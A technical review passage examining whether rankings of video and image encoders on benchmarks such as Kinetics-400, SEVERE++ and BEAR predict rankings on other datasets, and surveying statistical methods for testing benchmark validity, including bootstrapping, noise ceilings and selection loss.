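For some groups of visual tasks, one factor is nearly enough to explain how models rank. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) probed ten frozen models on videos of indoor scenes. The models ranked almost identically on estimating depth, telling objects apart and matching the same point in two views, with a rho of at least 0.91 for every pair of tasks. By the formula, one factor would cover at least 94% of the variation in rank.

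That factor didn't extend to camera position or to remembering where an object is after the camera has turned away. Camera position had a rho of at most 0.62 with those three tasks. DINOv2 was first or second on the three tasks about the visible scene, but its average error in the direction of a hidden object was 65°, compared with 36° for VideoMAE. The ranking for hidden objects correlated with the one for camera position (rho = 0.76) but not with the one for predicting the features of future frames.

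Training data and the choice of layer make individual places in these rankings less certain. Fast3R, a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, led on hidden objects with an error of 33°, but its training data included some of the test scenes. On the shortest clips, V-JEPA 2 was about 9° worse than VideoMAE in the main comparison, but it slightly beat VideoMAE's best result when Yin and colleagues took V-JEPA 2's features from an earlier layer. VideoMAE's good score may also not reflect memory, since the model did about as well with the last frame alone.

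The forecasting study by Walker and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Models that were better at interpreting the frames they saw were generally better at forecasting, but the relation was weaker among the strongest models. In three of the four tasks, the best model at interpreting frames was not the best at forecasting. Rho, calculated from the published scores for how closely forecasts matched reality, is 0.92 between forecasting pixels and forecasting depth, which both use the same indoor videos. It is only 0.25 between forecasting pixels and forecasting the paths of moving points, or 0.52 without one model that did exceptionally badly on points.

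Even the choice of metric can change how models rank on a single task. DINOv2 made the most accurate depth forecasts for individual clips, but came seventh of nine when Walker and colleagues compared the whole distribution of forecasts with the actual outcomes. A model that always predicts something close to the average can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Range restriction also matters, because a common factor looks stronger when the compared models differ widely in quality. In the 2020 image study, seven of the 13 models scored above 70% on ImageNet. Restricting the comparison to those seven lowers rho between ImageNet and recognition with frozen features from 0.89 to 0.68, and rho between ImageNet and mostly frozen object detection from 0.50 to −0.43. Seven models are too few for either value to be significant, but the positive correlation with detection across all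 13 came entirely from the difference between the weaker and stronger models.

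## Whether newer model families behave differently

The nine video models whose ranking changed so much between datasets in 2022 were all convolutional networks, and video researchers have since moved almost entirely to transformers. If newer models rank the same across datasets, the 2022 result was partly specific to that generation of models, and someone choosing a model today can trust the rankings more.

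### Twenty-two models in three families

In *SEVERE++*, Thoker and colleagues extended their earlier tests to 22 pre-trained models, with more than 1,100 experiments on eight datasets and seven kinds of task. The models fall into three families:

- Ten convolutional models, which are the nine from 2022 and Tubelet-Contrast.
- Seven video-only transformers, which learned to fill in hidden parts of Kinetics-400 videos. All use ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million weights.
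- Five video-text transformers, also of ViT-B size, which learned to match videos or images to written descriptions. They are CLIP, ViCLIP, VindLU, LocoMotion and UMT. The experiments use only the part of each model that processes video.

The table gives rho, calculated from the published scores, between each family's ranking on Kinetics-400 and its ranking on 16 other tests, all after fine-tuning. Kinetics-400 is the reference because it's now the usual benchmark and because the transformers all score between 92% and 96% on UCF-101. In temporal localisation, the model must find when each action starts and ends in a long video.

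| Test | Convolutional (10) | Video-only (7) | Video-text (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| NTU-60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Gym-99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| UCF-101, 1,000 clips | 0.53 | 0.94 | −0.30 |
| Gym-99, 1,000 clips | 0.19 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| FX-S1 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| UB-S1 | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.80 |
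| Detection, UCF-101 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Repetition counting | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Arrow of time | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Localisation, THUMOS-14 | −0.07 | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Charades | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Detection, AVA | −0.25 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Localisation, ActivityNet | 0.00 | 0.65 | −0.80 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The video-only transformers keep their ranking much better than the convolutional models do. Every value in their column is positive, including for first-person kitchen videos and film clips. Thoker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about domains, finding a strong positive correlation for these transformers that the convolutional models lacked.

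They are more pessimistic about small training sets, describing the video-only models' results with 1,000 clips as only weakly correlated with Kinetics-400. Their scores don't support this for UCF-101, where rho is 0.94. (Both 1,000-clip values use six models, because the published table leaves out MGM.)

Most of the individual rho values are uncertain. With seven models, rho has to reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero, and with five it has to reach 1. The 16 tests in a column also use the same models, so an unlucky choice of models would affect the whole column.

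The families also differ in how much a user would lose by picking the model with the highest Kinetics-400 score. Among the video-only transformers, that model is SIGMA. On the 15 of 16 tests scored in per cent, SIGMA comes within two points of its family's best model 12 times. The convolutional pick, TCLR, does so on eight tests, and the video-text pick, ViCLIP, on six. SIGMA falls furthest behind on the bar circles of UB-S1, where it scores 79.9% and MME scores 91.2%.

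On Vault, one of the FineGym subsets, the order reverses even among the video-only models, with a rho of −0.63 with Kinetics-400. But all seven models score between 21.6% and 25.1% there, compared with 16.7% for a transformer with no pre-training, so none of them is a good choice for Vault.

### Why the video-only transformers keep their order

Much of the agreement comes from a split into two groups. SIGMA, MME and MGM score between 80.6% and 81.3% on Kinetics-400, and the other four score between 79.0% and 80.0%. The same three are also the top three on UCF-101, NTU-60, Gym-99, Something-Something-v2, THUMOS-14 and Charades. The order within the groups is less stable. For example, EVEREST is last of the seven on Kinetics-400 but fourth on Gym-99.

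Thoker and colleagues attribute the leading group's results to its training goals. MME and SIGMA reconstruct something more abstract than pixels, and MGM uses motion to choose which parts of the video to hide. The motion explanation is less secure, because MGMAE also hides parts according to motion and is in the lower group. However, MGMAE had only 200 passes through the training data, compared with 800 for each of the leading three.

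A likely reason for the stable order is that the seven video-only models are so alike. They are all variants of one method, which hides most of a video and trains the model to predict the missing part, so a better variant may be better at nearly everything. The convolutional models learned from much more varied goals, and each goal favours different tasks. The transformer architecture can't be the whole reason for the stable order, since the video-text models use it too and their average rho is close to zero.

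An experiment in *Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* (Bhowmik, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. VideoMAE and SIGMA normally hide the same patches in every frame of a clip. Bhowmik and colleagues retrained both models, changing only the masking, so that the hidden regions formed clusters and shifted smoothly from frame to frame. Kinetics-400 accuracy rose by 0.5 points for VideoMAE and 0.6 for SIGMA. Both models also improved on all eight tests of the SEVERE benchmark, with gains from almost nothing to 7 points (SIGMA with 1,000 clips of Gym-99).

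When two models differ in only one respect, the one with a small lead on Kinetics-400 can also lead on almost every other benchmark. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because researchers usually publish a change only if it improves most of their results.

Vandeghen and colleagues list Kinetics-400 and SEVERE scores for eight masked transformers, which allows a partial check of newer models. *SEVERE++* includes five of the eight. The other three are SMILE and two versions of TrackMAE, the team's own model, which also learns to predict how points move through a video.

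| SEVERE test | Rho with Kinetics-400, eight masked models |
|---|---|
| Gym-99 | 0.92 |
| Charades | 0.89 |
| UCF-101, 1,000 clips | 0.84 |
| UB-S1 | 0.77 |
| FX-S1 | 0.72 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 0.70 |
| Gym-99, 1,000 clips | 0.67 |
| Repetition counting | −0.06 |

The order again largely holds, except in counting, where the two models that lead on Kinetics-400, SMILE and the stronger TrackMAE, are tied for fifth. Both learned to reconstruct features from CLIP, and they contribute a lot to the agreement. Without them, rho on Something-Something-v2 would be only 0.26. Kinetics-400 again separates a clearly stronger group from the rest better than it orders similar models.

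The results for the video-text models are harder to explain, partly because there are only five models. CLIP accounts for some of the disagreement. It ranks second on Kinetics-400, with 81.8%, but last on both gymnastics subsets and on all seven tests that go beyond naming an action. On one of those tests, arrow of time, it performs at chance. CLIP was trained on still images, and many Kinetics actions are recognisable from a single frame. Leaving CLIP out would raise rho on Charades from 0.20 to 0.80, though four models are too few to establish much. On FX-S1, rho would still be negative.

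### Pre-training with labels

The families also differ in how well supervised pre-training works. The model pre-trained on Kinetics-400's labels is usually the best of the convolutional models, but the supervised transformer is usually the worst of its group. It scores 59.5% on Something-Something-v2, which is 8.5 points below the weakest video-only model and also below the supervised convolutional network's 60.8%. On Gym-99 it scores 76.5%, while the seven self-supervised transformers score between 82.5% and 90.7%.

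Kinetics-400 may be too small to train this transformer well from labels alone. A ViT-B trained from random weights reaches 69.1% on Kinetics-400, about ten points below the weakest of the seven models pretrained to fill in hidden parts of their input. For the convolutional network, training from random weights is only about four points below the weakest self-supervised model.

Labels still help when the new task resembles Kinetics and has few examples. With 1,000 clips of UCF-101, the supervised transformer scores 81.8%, ahead of every video-only model except SIGMA. Thoker and colleagues attribute this to the many actions that UCF-101 shares with Kinetics-400. With 1,000 clips of gymnastics, where few actions overlap, the supervised transformer scores 23.8%, below all but one of the six self-supervised models in the published table.

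The 2022 study's finding that supervised pre-training is the safe choice was correct for the network it tested, but it does not hold for these transformers.

### Fine-grained actions and the effect of pooling

In *SEVERE++*, Thoker and colleagues write that results on its two hardest gymnastics subsets, FX-S1 and UB-S1, are "almost inversely correlated to Kinetics-400 performance". If this held for any set of models, someone who needed a model to tell similar movements apart should choose one that did badly on this standard benchmark.

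Across all 22 models, rho with Kinetics-400 is negative, at −0.45 for FX-S1 and −0.47 for UB-S1, but the relation looks very different within model families. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Family | Kinetics-400 | FX-S1 | Rho within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (10) | 66.2 | 65.9 | 0.33 |
| Video-only (7) | 80.2 | 42.5 | 0.68 |
| Video-text (5) | 80.6 | 58.4 | −0.50 |

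In the two larger families, models that do better on Kinetics-400 also tend to do better on FX-S1. The correlation is negative only among the five video-text models, and ranking five models at random would give a rho of −0.5 or lower more than a fifth of the time. The overall correlation is negative mainly because the convolutional models score low on Kinetics-400 and high on FX-S1, while the video-only transformers show the opposite pattern.

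This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups weakens or reverses when the groups are pooled. The size of the effect can be worked out. Let x be a model's score on Kinetics-400 and y its score on FX-S1. A correlation has the same sign as the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) over all the models, where x̄ and ȳ are the overall averages. This sum splits exactly into two parts:

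Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ n_g (x̄_g − x̄)(ȳ_g − ȳ) + Σ (x − x̄_g)(y − ȳ_g)

Here n_g is the number of models in family g, and x̄_g and ȳ_g are that family's averages. The first part on the right depends only on differences between families, and the second only on differences between models of the same family. For FX-S1 the numbers are

−1,231 = −1,275 + 44

The negative relation comes entirely from differences between families, and differences within families slightly reduce it. The ordinary correlation between scores (r) is −0.60 when all the models are pooled, but 0.21 after subtracting each family's averages.

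On UB-S1, the within-family part is slightly negative but makes up only about 1% of the total. Rho is 0.19 for the convolutional models, 0.29 for the video-only transformers and −0.80 for the video-text models.

The gap between families on these subsets probably comes more from the networks themselves than from what they learned in pre-training. Without pre-training, the convolutional network scores 46.6% on FX-S1, a small dataset, and the video-only transformer scores 10.5%, so the transformer starts 36 points behind. On average, pre-training adds 32 points to the transformer's score and 19 to the convolutional network's. The extra 13 points do not make up for the transformers' poor start on small datasets.

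The families also receive different input. The convolutional models take 32 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, the video-only transformers take 16 frames at 224 by 224, and the video-text models take 8 frames, also at 224 by 224. More frames may help a model distinguish one leap from another.

The pooled figures still matter to someone who can choose a model from any family. For that person, the model with the highest Kinetics-400 score is a poor choice for gymnastics. ViCLIP scores 82.4% on Kinetics-400 and 57.3% on FX-S1, while Tubelet-Contrast scores 65.8% and 80.1%. The next table gives the best self-supervised or video-text result in each family.

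| Test | Convolutional | Video-only | Video-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 68.1 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs | 43.6 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| Gym-99, 1,000 clips | 44.6 | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| FX-S1 | 80.1 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Counting error (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.152 | 0.321 |
| Charades | 12.2 | 23.6 | 44.9 |

Each family leads on at least two of the seven tests. The convolutional models are far behind on Kinetics-400, but they are the best choice for gymnastics with few labels and for counting repetitions. A ranking that works well among the video-only transformers can therefore fail badly as a guide to choosing between a transformer and an older convolutional network.

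### BEAR's six architectures on eighteen datasets

*SEVERE++* shares some researchers and many tests with the 2022 study, so an independent study is a useful check. In *A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning with a New Benchmark*, Deng, Yang and Chen (2023) compared models on BEAR, their collection of 18 datasets. Its videos include crimes recorded by surveillance cameras, sign language, people filmed from drones, factory work and simulated surgery.

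*SEVERE++* compares pre-training goals within each family, while Deng and colleagues compared six architectures. TSN and TSM apply an image network to separate frames. I3D and the non-local network use convolutions that span space and time. TimeSformer and VideoSwin are transformers. They pre-trained one version of each architecture on Kinetics-400 with its labels and another without them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the first column of scores is for the versions that used labels.

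| Architecture | Kinetics-400 | BEAR average, supervised | BEAR average, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 77.6 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| VideoSwin | 77.6 | 66.5 | 62.3 |
| TSM | 76.4 | 68.1 | 63.4 |
| TimeSformer | 75.8 | 64.3 | 57.2 |
| I3D | 74.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| Non-local | 73.9 | 64.8 | 59.4 |

Rho between Kinetics-400 and the supervised BEAR average is 0.03, but it would be 0.60 without TSN, which ties for first on Kinetics-400 and comes last on BEAR. TSN classifies frames separately and averages the results, so it can't use their order. This does little harm on Kinetics-400, but it matters for gestures and gymnastics. TSM, which is similar but passes some features between neighbouring frames, comes first on BEAR.

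Rho on individual datasets depends heavily on their similarity to Kinetics. It is 0.93 on both Mini-HACS and Mini-Sports1M, which Deng and colleagues describe as close to Kinetics-400 in actions and viewpoints, but −0.43 on FineGym and −0.70 on WLASL, the sign-language dataset. With six models, only the two high values are significant, but the difference is in the direction expected from the 2022 study.

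The six architectures finish in the same order in both BEAR columns, which has a 1 in 720 probability of happening by chance. The exact match is partly luck, because TSN and TimeSformer are almost tied in the self-supervised column. Still, the architectures seem to differ in some general quality that persists when the pre-training changes, and their Kinetics-400 scores don't capture it. An average over 18 varied datasets gives a more stable ranking than the standard benchmark does.

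BEAR also disagrees with *SEVERE++* about whether pre-training with labels works better. Supervised pre-training gave a higher BEAR average than self-supervised pre-training for all six architectures, including both transformers, by 4 to 7 points. The most likely reason is that the self-supervised methods differed. BEAR used a contrastive method, ρMoCo, whereas the transformers that beat supervised training in *SEVERE++* all learned by filling in hidden parts of their input.

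They also tested one model of that newer kind, VideoMAE, on training sets with 2 to 16 examples per class. Its released version scores 81.5% on Kinetics-400, higher than any of the six supervised models, yet it matched the best of them on fewer than half of the datasets. The ranking of the six supervised models also changed when labels were scarce, and TSM lost its clear lead.

*Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts* tested six self-supervised methods on 17 pairs of original and shifted benchmarks. Video models generally struggled when the context of an action changed, but masked and supervised training were more robust to such changes than the other methods.

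### Larger and newer models

All the transformers in *SEVERE++* are ViT-B size, but researchers often use larger ones. Vandeghen and colleagues list results in which moving from ViT-B to the larger ViT-L raises VideoMAE from 80.0% to 85.2% on Kinetics-400 and from 68.5% to 74.0% on Something-Something-v2. Both gains are larger than the gap between the best and worst of the seven video-only models. Including models of several sizes would therefore probably raise the correlations, at least on those two datasets, but it wouldn't make it easier to choose between models of the same size.

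The video-text models differ in training data as well as method. LocoMotion learned from 2.5 million videos, VindLU from 25 million video-text pairs, and CLIP from 400 million image-text pairs. UMT had also trained on videos from Kinetics-700, an enlarged version of Kinetics-400, so it had already seen material much like the benchmark. Thoker and colleagues say that a fair test would train all the methods on the same pairs, but that they lacked the resources to do this.

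As in 2022, all the models in a family shared the same fine-tuning settings, and the paper gives no error margins for the transformers. Scores for the same model differ between papers, which suggests that the margins are wide on the gymnastics subsets. VideoMAE scores 42.8% on FX-S1 and 65.3% on UB-S1 in *SEVERE++*, but 36.6% and 74.3% in Bhowmik and colleagues' results. At 36.6%, it would fall from third to fifth of the seven models on FX-S1, and the family's rho with Kinetics-400 would drop from 0.68 to 0.61.

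The newest general-purpose encoders are missing from these comparisons. V-JEPA 2, which did very well at detecting movement in video-game clips, doesn't appear in the SEVERE results of *SEVERE++*, Bhowmik and colleagues or Vandeghen and colleagues. It learned from far more video than the seven models trained on Kinetics-400, so their stable order is weak evidence about where it would rank among them on gymnastics, kitchen videos or small training sets.

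## How to test whether a benchmark ranking predicts

Published comparisons often omit the models or kind of data a user cares about, as the SEVERE results omit V-JEPA 2. The user then has to judge whether an existing ranking applies to their case. Researchers have developed several ways to check this, many of them for models of text or tabular data. Most need little more than scores for several models on each of several datasets.

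### Stating the claim and its conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their approach from psychology, where researchers have long asked what a score on an intelligence test allows them to conclude. On the account they adopt, a benchmark isn't valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to a conclusion that someone draws from its scores. If M stands for the measured scores, A for a set of assumptions and I for the conclusion, the argument has the form

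M and A → I

They recommend four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion exactly, including which models and tasks it covers.
2. List conditions that would make the conclusion follow from the scores.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

A broad conclusion is easier to check in parts. Freiesleben and Zezulka split the conclusion that progress on ImageNet is progress on image classification into three inferences, each building on the one before. The same conditions apply whether the conclusion is about scores or ranks.

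| Inference | What it concludes | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The result holds on new images of the same kind | The test data are independent of the models, come from independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Results are similar across related problems and data, and a score on one metric is informative about other metrics |
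| Conceptualisation | It holds for image classification in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the images represent their classes, and the metric reflects good performance |

ImageNet only partly meets some of these conditions. About 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. The top-5 metric allows for this, but it also accepts "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" as a correct answer for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. The extrapolation inference fails for absolute scores, which drop sharply after small changes in the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the inference still holds if limited to rankings, because models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image-classification benchmarks.

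The evidence for this verdict is strong for finished classifiers and training recipes, but weaker for representations that people download and adapt. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Kornblith and colleagues as evidence that rankings are preserved almost perfectly, yet the rank correlation (rho) was only 0.48 with publicly released weights and frozen features. On the retinal photographs that Fang and colleagues used, it was 0.30 even after fine-tuning.

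In the fourth step, we should therefore conclude only that if two downloaded encoders were trained in similar ways and one leads by a wide margin on ImageNet, the leader will probably also do better on average across a range of web photographs. The evidence doesn't support the same confidence when the encoders' ImageNet scores are close, or when the images come from one particular hospital.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

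A researcher who decides what counts as good agreement between two rankings only after measuring that agreement can usually find a favourable reading. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) set most of the standard beforehand. SHELF is a collection of 62,899 documents that language models wrote on assigned subjects from 21 Library of Congress classes. It ranks text encoders, which turn a document into a list of features, as image encoders do with a picture.

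Since the documents are artificial, Bommarito checked the ranking against two collections of real text, passages from Project Gutenberg books and library catalogue records from LCSHBench. The rule required at least three of four kinds of task to have a rho of at least 0.6 against both collections, with the lower end of the 95% interval above zero. The table gives the results, with the intervals in brackets.

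| Task | Rho with Gutenberg | Rho with catalogue records |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a document's subject | 0.87 (0.61 to 0.98) | 0.77 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Finding documents on a subject | 0.81 (0.59 to 0.91) | 0.90 (0.75 to 0.96) |
| Grouping documents without labels | 0.92 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.85 to 0.98) |
| Judging whether two documents share a subject | 0.91 (0.74 to 0.96) | 0.94 (0.82 to 0.98) |

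All eight comparisons passed, both before and after Bommarito removed three weak models that might have inflated the agreement. Scores transferred much less well than rankings. A simple word-counting classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 out of 1 on SHELF but 0.32 on the book passages.

Bommarito already knew the approximate results for the top row when choosing the rule, so only the other three rows were real predictions. Those three also reuse the same documents, labels and features, so they count for less than three separate confirmations. The pass mark of 0.6 is lenient, because by the normal approximation used earlier, about 29% of model pairs still change order at that rho. Even so, only two of the thirteen settings in the 2022 video study would reach it.

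### Resampling models as well as test items

The intervals in the table come from bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample. Bommarito's program made 2,000 random draws of 24 models from the original 24 and computed rho for each draw. It drew with replacement, so a draw usually repeats some models and omits others. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting rho values.

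Resampling models estimates whether two rankings would still agree if someone compared other models. The program can resample test documents instead, but that estimates how much a model's score would change with other documents of the same kind. In SHELF, the 0.32 on book passages has an interval of only 0.29 to 0.34, because there are many passages. The rho of 0.87 has a much wider interval, and narrowing it would take more models, since more passages would hardly help.

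Small sets of models can be misleading. In Bommarito's results, the rho between scores for naming a document's subject and scores for naming its genre was 0.45 for the first nine models and 0.82 for all 24. The first nine were mostly small, cheap models, so range restriction may explain part of the difference.

The sample of nine video models from 2022 has the same weakness. If nine models are drawn from it with replacement, the chance of omitting VideoMoCo is (8/9)⁹, or about 35%. Without VideoMoCo, the rho between UCF-101 and EPIC-Kitchens is 0.62 instead of 0.27. An interval from resampled test clips would not reflect this dependence on a single model.

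Models from one family tend to score alike, so ten sizes of the same network provide much less information than ten unrelated models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) account for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by resampling whole families of language models instead of individual models.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly because they measure the same ability, or merely because they test models in the same way. Psychologists separate these possibilities by checking that measures of the same thing agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different things agree less (discriminant validity).

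Desai and colleagues applied both checks to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded as unreliable or too easy. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed with one another, but often as strongly across different abilities as within the same one. Many safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose agreed only weakly. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same format for answers and scoring had twice the effect on agreement as sharing a purpose (0.275 against 0.138).

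The BBQ benchmark, for example, is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (0.07 to 0.23).

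For visual encoders, the adaptation method is the counterpart of the format. The same kind of check is possible for the 2022 video models, again using rho calculated from the published scores.

| Rankings compared | Dataset | Adaptation | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, both fine-tuned | Different | Same | 0.97 |
| UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, both frozen | Different | Same | 0.90 |
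| UCF-101, frozen and fine-tuned | Same | Different | 0.10 |
| Kinetics-400, frozen and fine-tuned | Same | Different | −0.23 |

The rankings depend far more on how researchers adapted the models than on which of the two datasets they used. If the rankings mainly reflected how well each representation captures the actions in a dataset, the bottom two values should be high as well. Someone who saw only the top row might conclude that both benchmarks measure a general quality of the representation.

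### How many datasets make the order stable

One dataset may favour a model by luck, so averaging over many gives a steadier ranking. *STRABLE* (2026) estimates how many are enough when comparing methods that learn from tables of mixed numbers and text. It uses 108 tables from areas such as commerce and food. Rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables agree with a tau of about 0.86, which means they order about 7% of pairs of methods differently. The ranking from all 108 tables has an estimated tau of 0.93 with the ranking that an unlimited supply of similar tables would give, which means about 3.5% of pairs would be ordered differently.

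The second figure is higher partly because 108 tables are more than 54, and partly because a comparison of two samples includes the chance errors of both. A short calculation shows how this works. Let Δ be the average gap between two models over all datasets of some kind, and let ν be the standard deviation of that gap from one dataset to the next. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, an average over N random datasets puts the two models in the right order with probability

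p = Φ(Δ√N / ν)

If Δ is 1 point and ν is 5 points, one dataset gives the right order 58% of the time, 25 datasets 84%, and 100 datasets 98%. Two independent benchmarks of 25 datasets each will rank this pair in opposite orders with probability 2p(1 − p), or 27%, although each is wrong only 16% of the time.

The formula also shows why a stable ranking may be of little use to someone with one dataset. Even if they knew the true average order, the model that is better on average would win on their dataset with probability only Φ(Δ/ν), which is 58% in this example. Adding more datasets to the benchmark wouldn't raise that probability.

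GDT and CtP, two of the 2022 video models, are an extreme case. Over the twelve downstream settings scored out of 100, GDT leads by an average of 0.3 points, but the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points. If those figures were exact, it would take about 1,500 such settings to tell with 90% confidence which model is better on average. Knowing that still wouldn't help a user choose between them, because GDT is 17 points ahead with 1,000 clips of UCF-101 and 13 points behind on gymnastic leaps. The user needs to know which of those settings is more like their own problem.

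In *STRABLE*, the ranking was mostly stable across fields of application, but tau was only 0.09 between the rankings on the third of the tables with the most words per cell and the third with the fewest. The ranking depended much more on how the data were built than on which field they came from. A radiologist choosing an image benchmark might likewise do better to match image size, texture and number of labels than to pick one because its name includes "medical".

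### Noise ceilings

When a benchmark and a new dataset rank models differently, the new dataset may just be too small to rank them reliably. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by measuring how well a benchmark agrees with a random subset of itself the same size as the new dataset. This agreement is the noise ceiling, and only the gap between it and the observed agreement counts as evidence that the benchmark and the dataset measure different things.

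One search tool collects test questions on a chosen topic from more than 20 collections for language models. In some cases, models ranked in much the same order on the collected questions as on a specialised benchmark, but in others the order partly reversed. For example, top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked almost last on passage-completion questions about the same religion.

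*STRABLE* uses a similar check for its eight fields of application. For each field, it draws 200 random sets of tables from the whole collection, each with as many tables as the field has, and measures how closely each set's ranking matches the full one. Only food, with six tables and a tau of 0.27, fell below the range that held 95% of the random sets. Education was borderline at 0.54. With eight fields, at least one would fall below its range by luck about 18% of the time, so the food result is weak evidence on its own. It is more credible because the food tables include product reviews with unusually varied wording, and the order of the methods also changed with long text elsewhere.

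Repeated training runs provide another kind of ceiling, which the 2022 video study makes it possible to estimate. On UB-S1, the circles around the uneven bars, the nine models' average scores have a variance of 5.4. Single fine-tuning runs of one model have a variance of about 1.4, so an average of three runs has about 0.5. The share of the variance that would recur if someone repeated all the runs is

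(5.4 − 0.5) / 5.4 ≈ 0.91

Two complete repeats of the experiment should therefore give scores that correlate at about 0.91. Their ranks would agree somewhat less, because five of the models are nearly tied. The rho of 0.18 between UB-S1 and UCF-101 is still far lower than this would explain, so noise in fine-tuning can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The 0.91 estimate doesn't account for other sources of chance, such as a different random initialisation for pre-training.

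### What picking the winner costs

For someone who will use only one model, a more useful measure than rho or tau is the accuracy they give up by trusting the benchmark:

loss = best score on the new data − score there of the benchmark's winner

Of the nine video models, GDT scores highest on UCF-101, but on the gymnastic leaps of FX-S1 it scores 66.0%, 13.1 points below the best model, CtP, at 79.1%. Picking a model at random gives a baseline for judging this gap. The nine models average 64.3% on FX-S1, so a random pick would fall 14.8 points short of CtP on average, and following UCF-101 was only slightly better.

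| Setting | Rho with UCF-101 | Loss from picking GDT | Average loss from a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-99, 1,000 clips | 0.50 | 0 | 14.5 |
| FX-S1 | 0.47 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs | 0.27 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| UB-S1 | 0.18 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Arrow of time | 0.07 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Detection, AVA | −0.28 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Rho is not a reliable measure of how much is lost by choosing the top model on UCF-101, because it summarises all nine models, while the loss depends only on the chosen model and the best one for the task. Gym-99 with 1,000 clips and FX-S1 have almost the same rho, but this choice loses nothing on one and 13 points on the other. The chosen model, GDT, is better than a random pick on AVA, where rho is slightly negative, and worse than one on UB-S1, where rho is positive.

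The loss is unstable because it can change completely if another model narrowly wins the benchmark. It is best reported together with rho and for several datasets.

A benchmark closer to the new data can reduce the loss, but not reliably. CtP ranks first on the full Gym-99 dataset, so choosing a model by its Gym-99 score instead of its UCF-101 score would have lost nothing on FX-S1 or UB-S1. But on Vault, another part of the same gymnastics collection, CtP is ten points behind GDT.

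Finding the best model can take fewer datasets than ranking all the models. In the simplest statistical model in *STRABLE*, the number of datasets needed to tell two models apart is proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between their scores. If the best model leads by 2 points and the closest pair is 0.5 points apart, finding the best model takes about a sixteenth as many datasets as ranking them all. This advantage disappears when the top two are nearly tied, but then choosing the wrong one lowers performance only slightly on average.

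Users may care about more than accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a decision as a further inference with its own conditions. The decision rule must reflect what is useful to the person deciding, be fair across subgroups and avoid wider harm. A clinic could reasonably prefer a model that scores a point lower overall but is more reliable for a group of patients whom the top-ranked model often misdiagnoses.

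### Predicting without labels for the new data

When new data have no labels, performance prediction methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its outputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. One method learns a confidence threshold and uses the share of new images above it as the model's predicted accuracy. Another relies on how often models agree with one another. The table shows the rho between predicted and actual performance for these two methods.

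| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| New test images for ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods work best when the benchmark ranking already predicts well, which is when they are least needed. The ranking predicts the order of models on the new ImageNet images almost perfectly. It doesn't predict the order on the tumour images, and these two methods fail there as well. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about some subgroups. In a dataset of celebrity faces, for example, models learned that blond hair usually goes with women, and then confidently classified blond men as not blond. If several models share this mistake, their agreement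 can be mistaken for accuracy.

The size of the shift doesn't seem to determine whether a score predicts accuracy. On NICO++, which changes the backgrounds of objects drastically, nine of the ten methods had scores whose correlation with accuracy was above 0.7. The tenth had a correlation of −0.78, probably because a lower score on that method means higher accuracy.

All these methods need a finished classifier with the right classes. They can't compare downloaded encoders until someone has trained a classifier on each, which usually takes at least a few labels.

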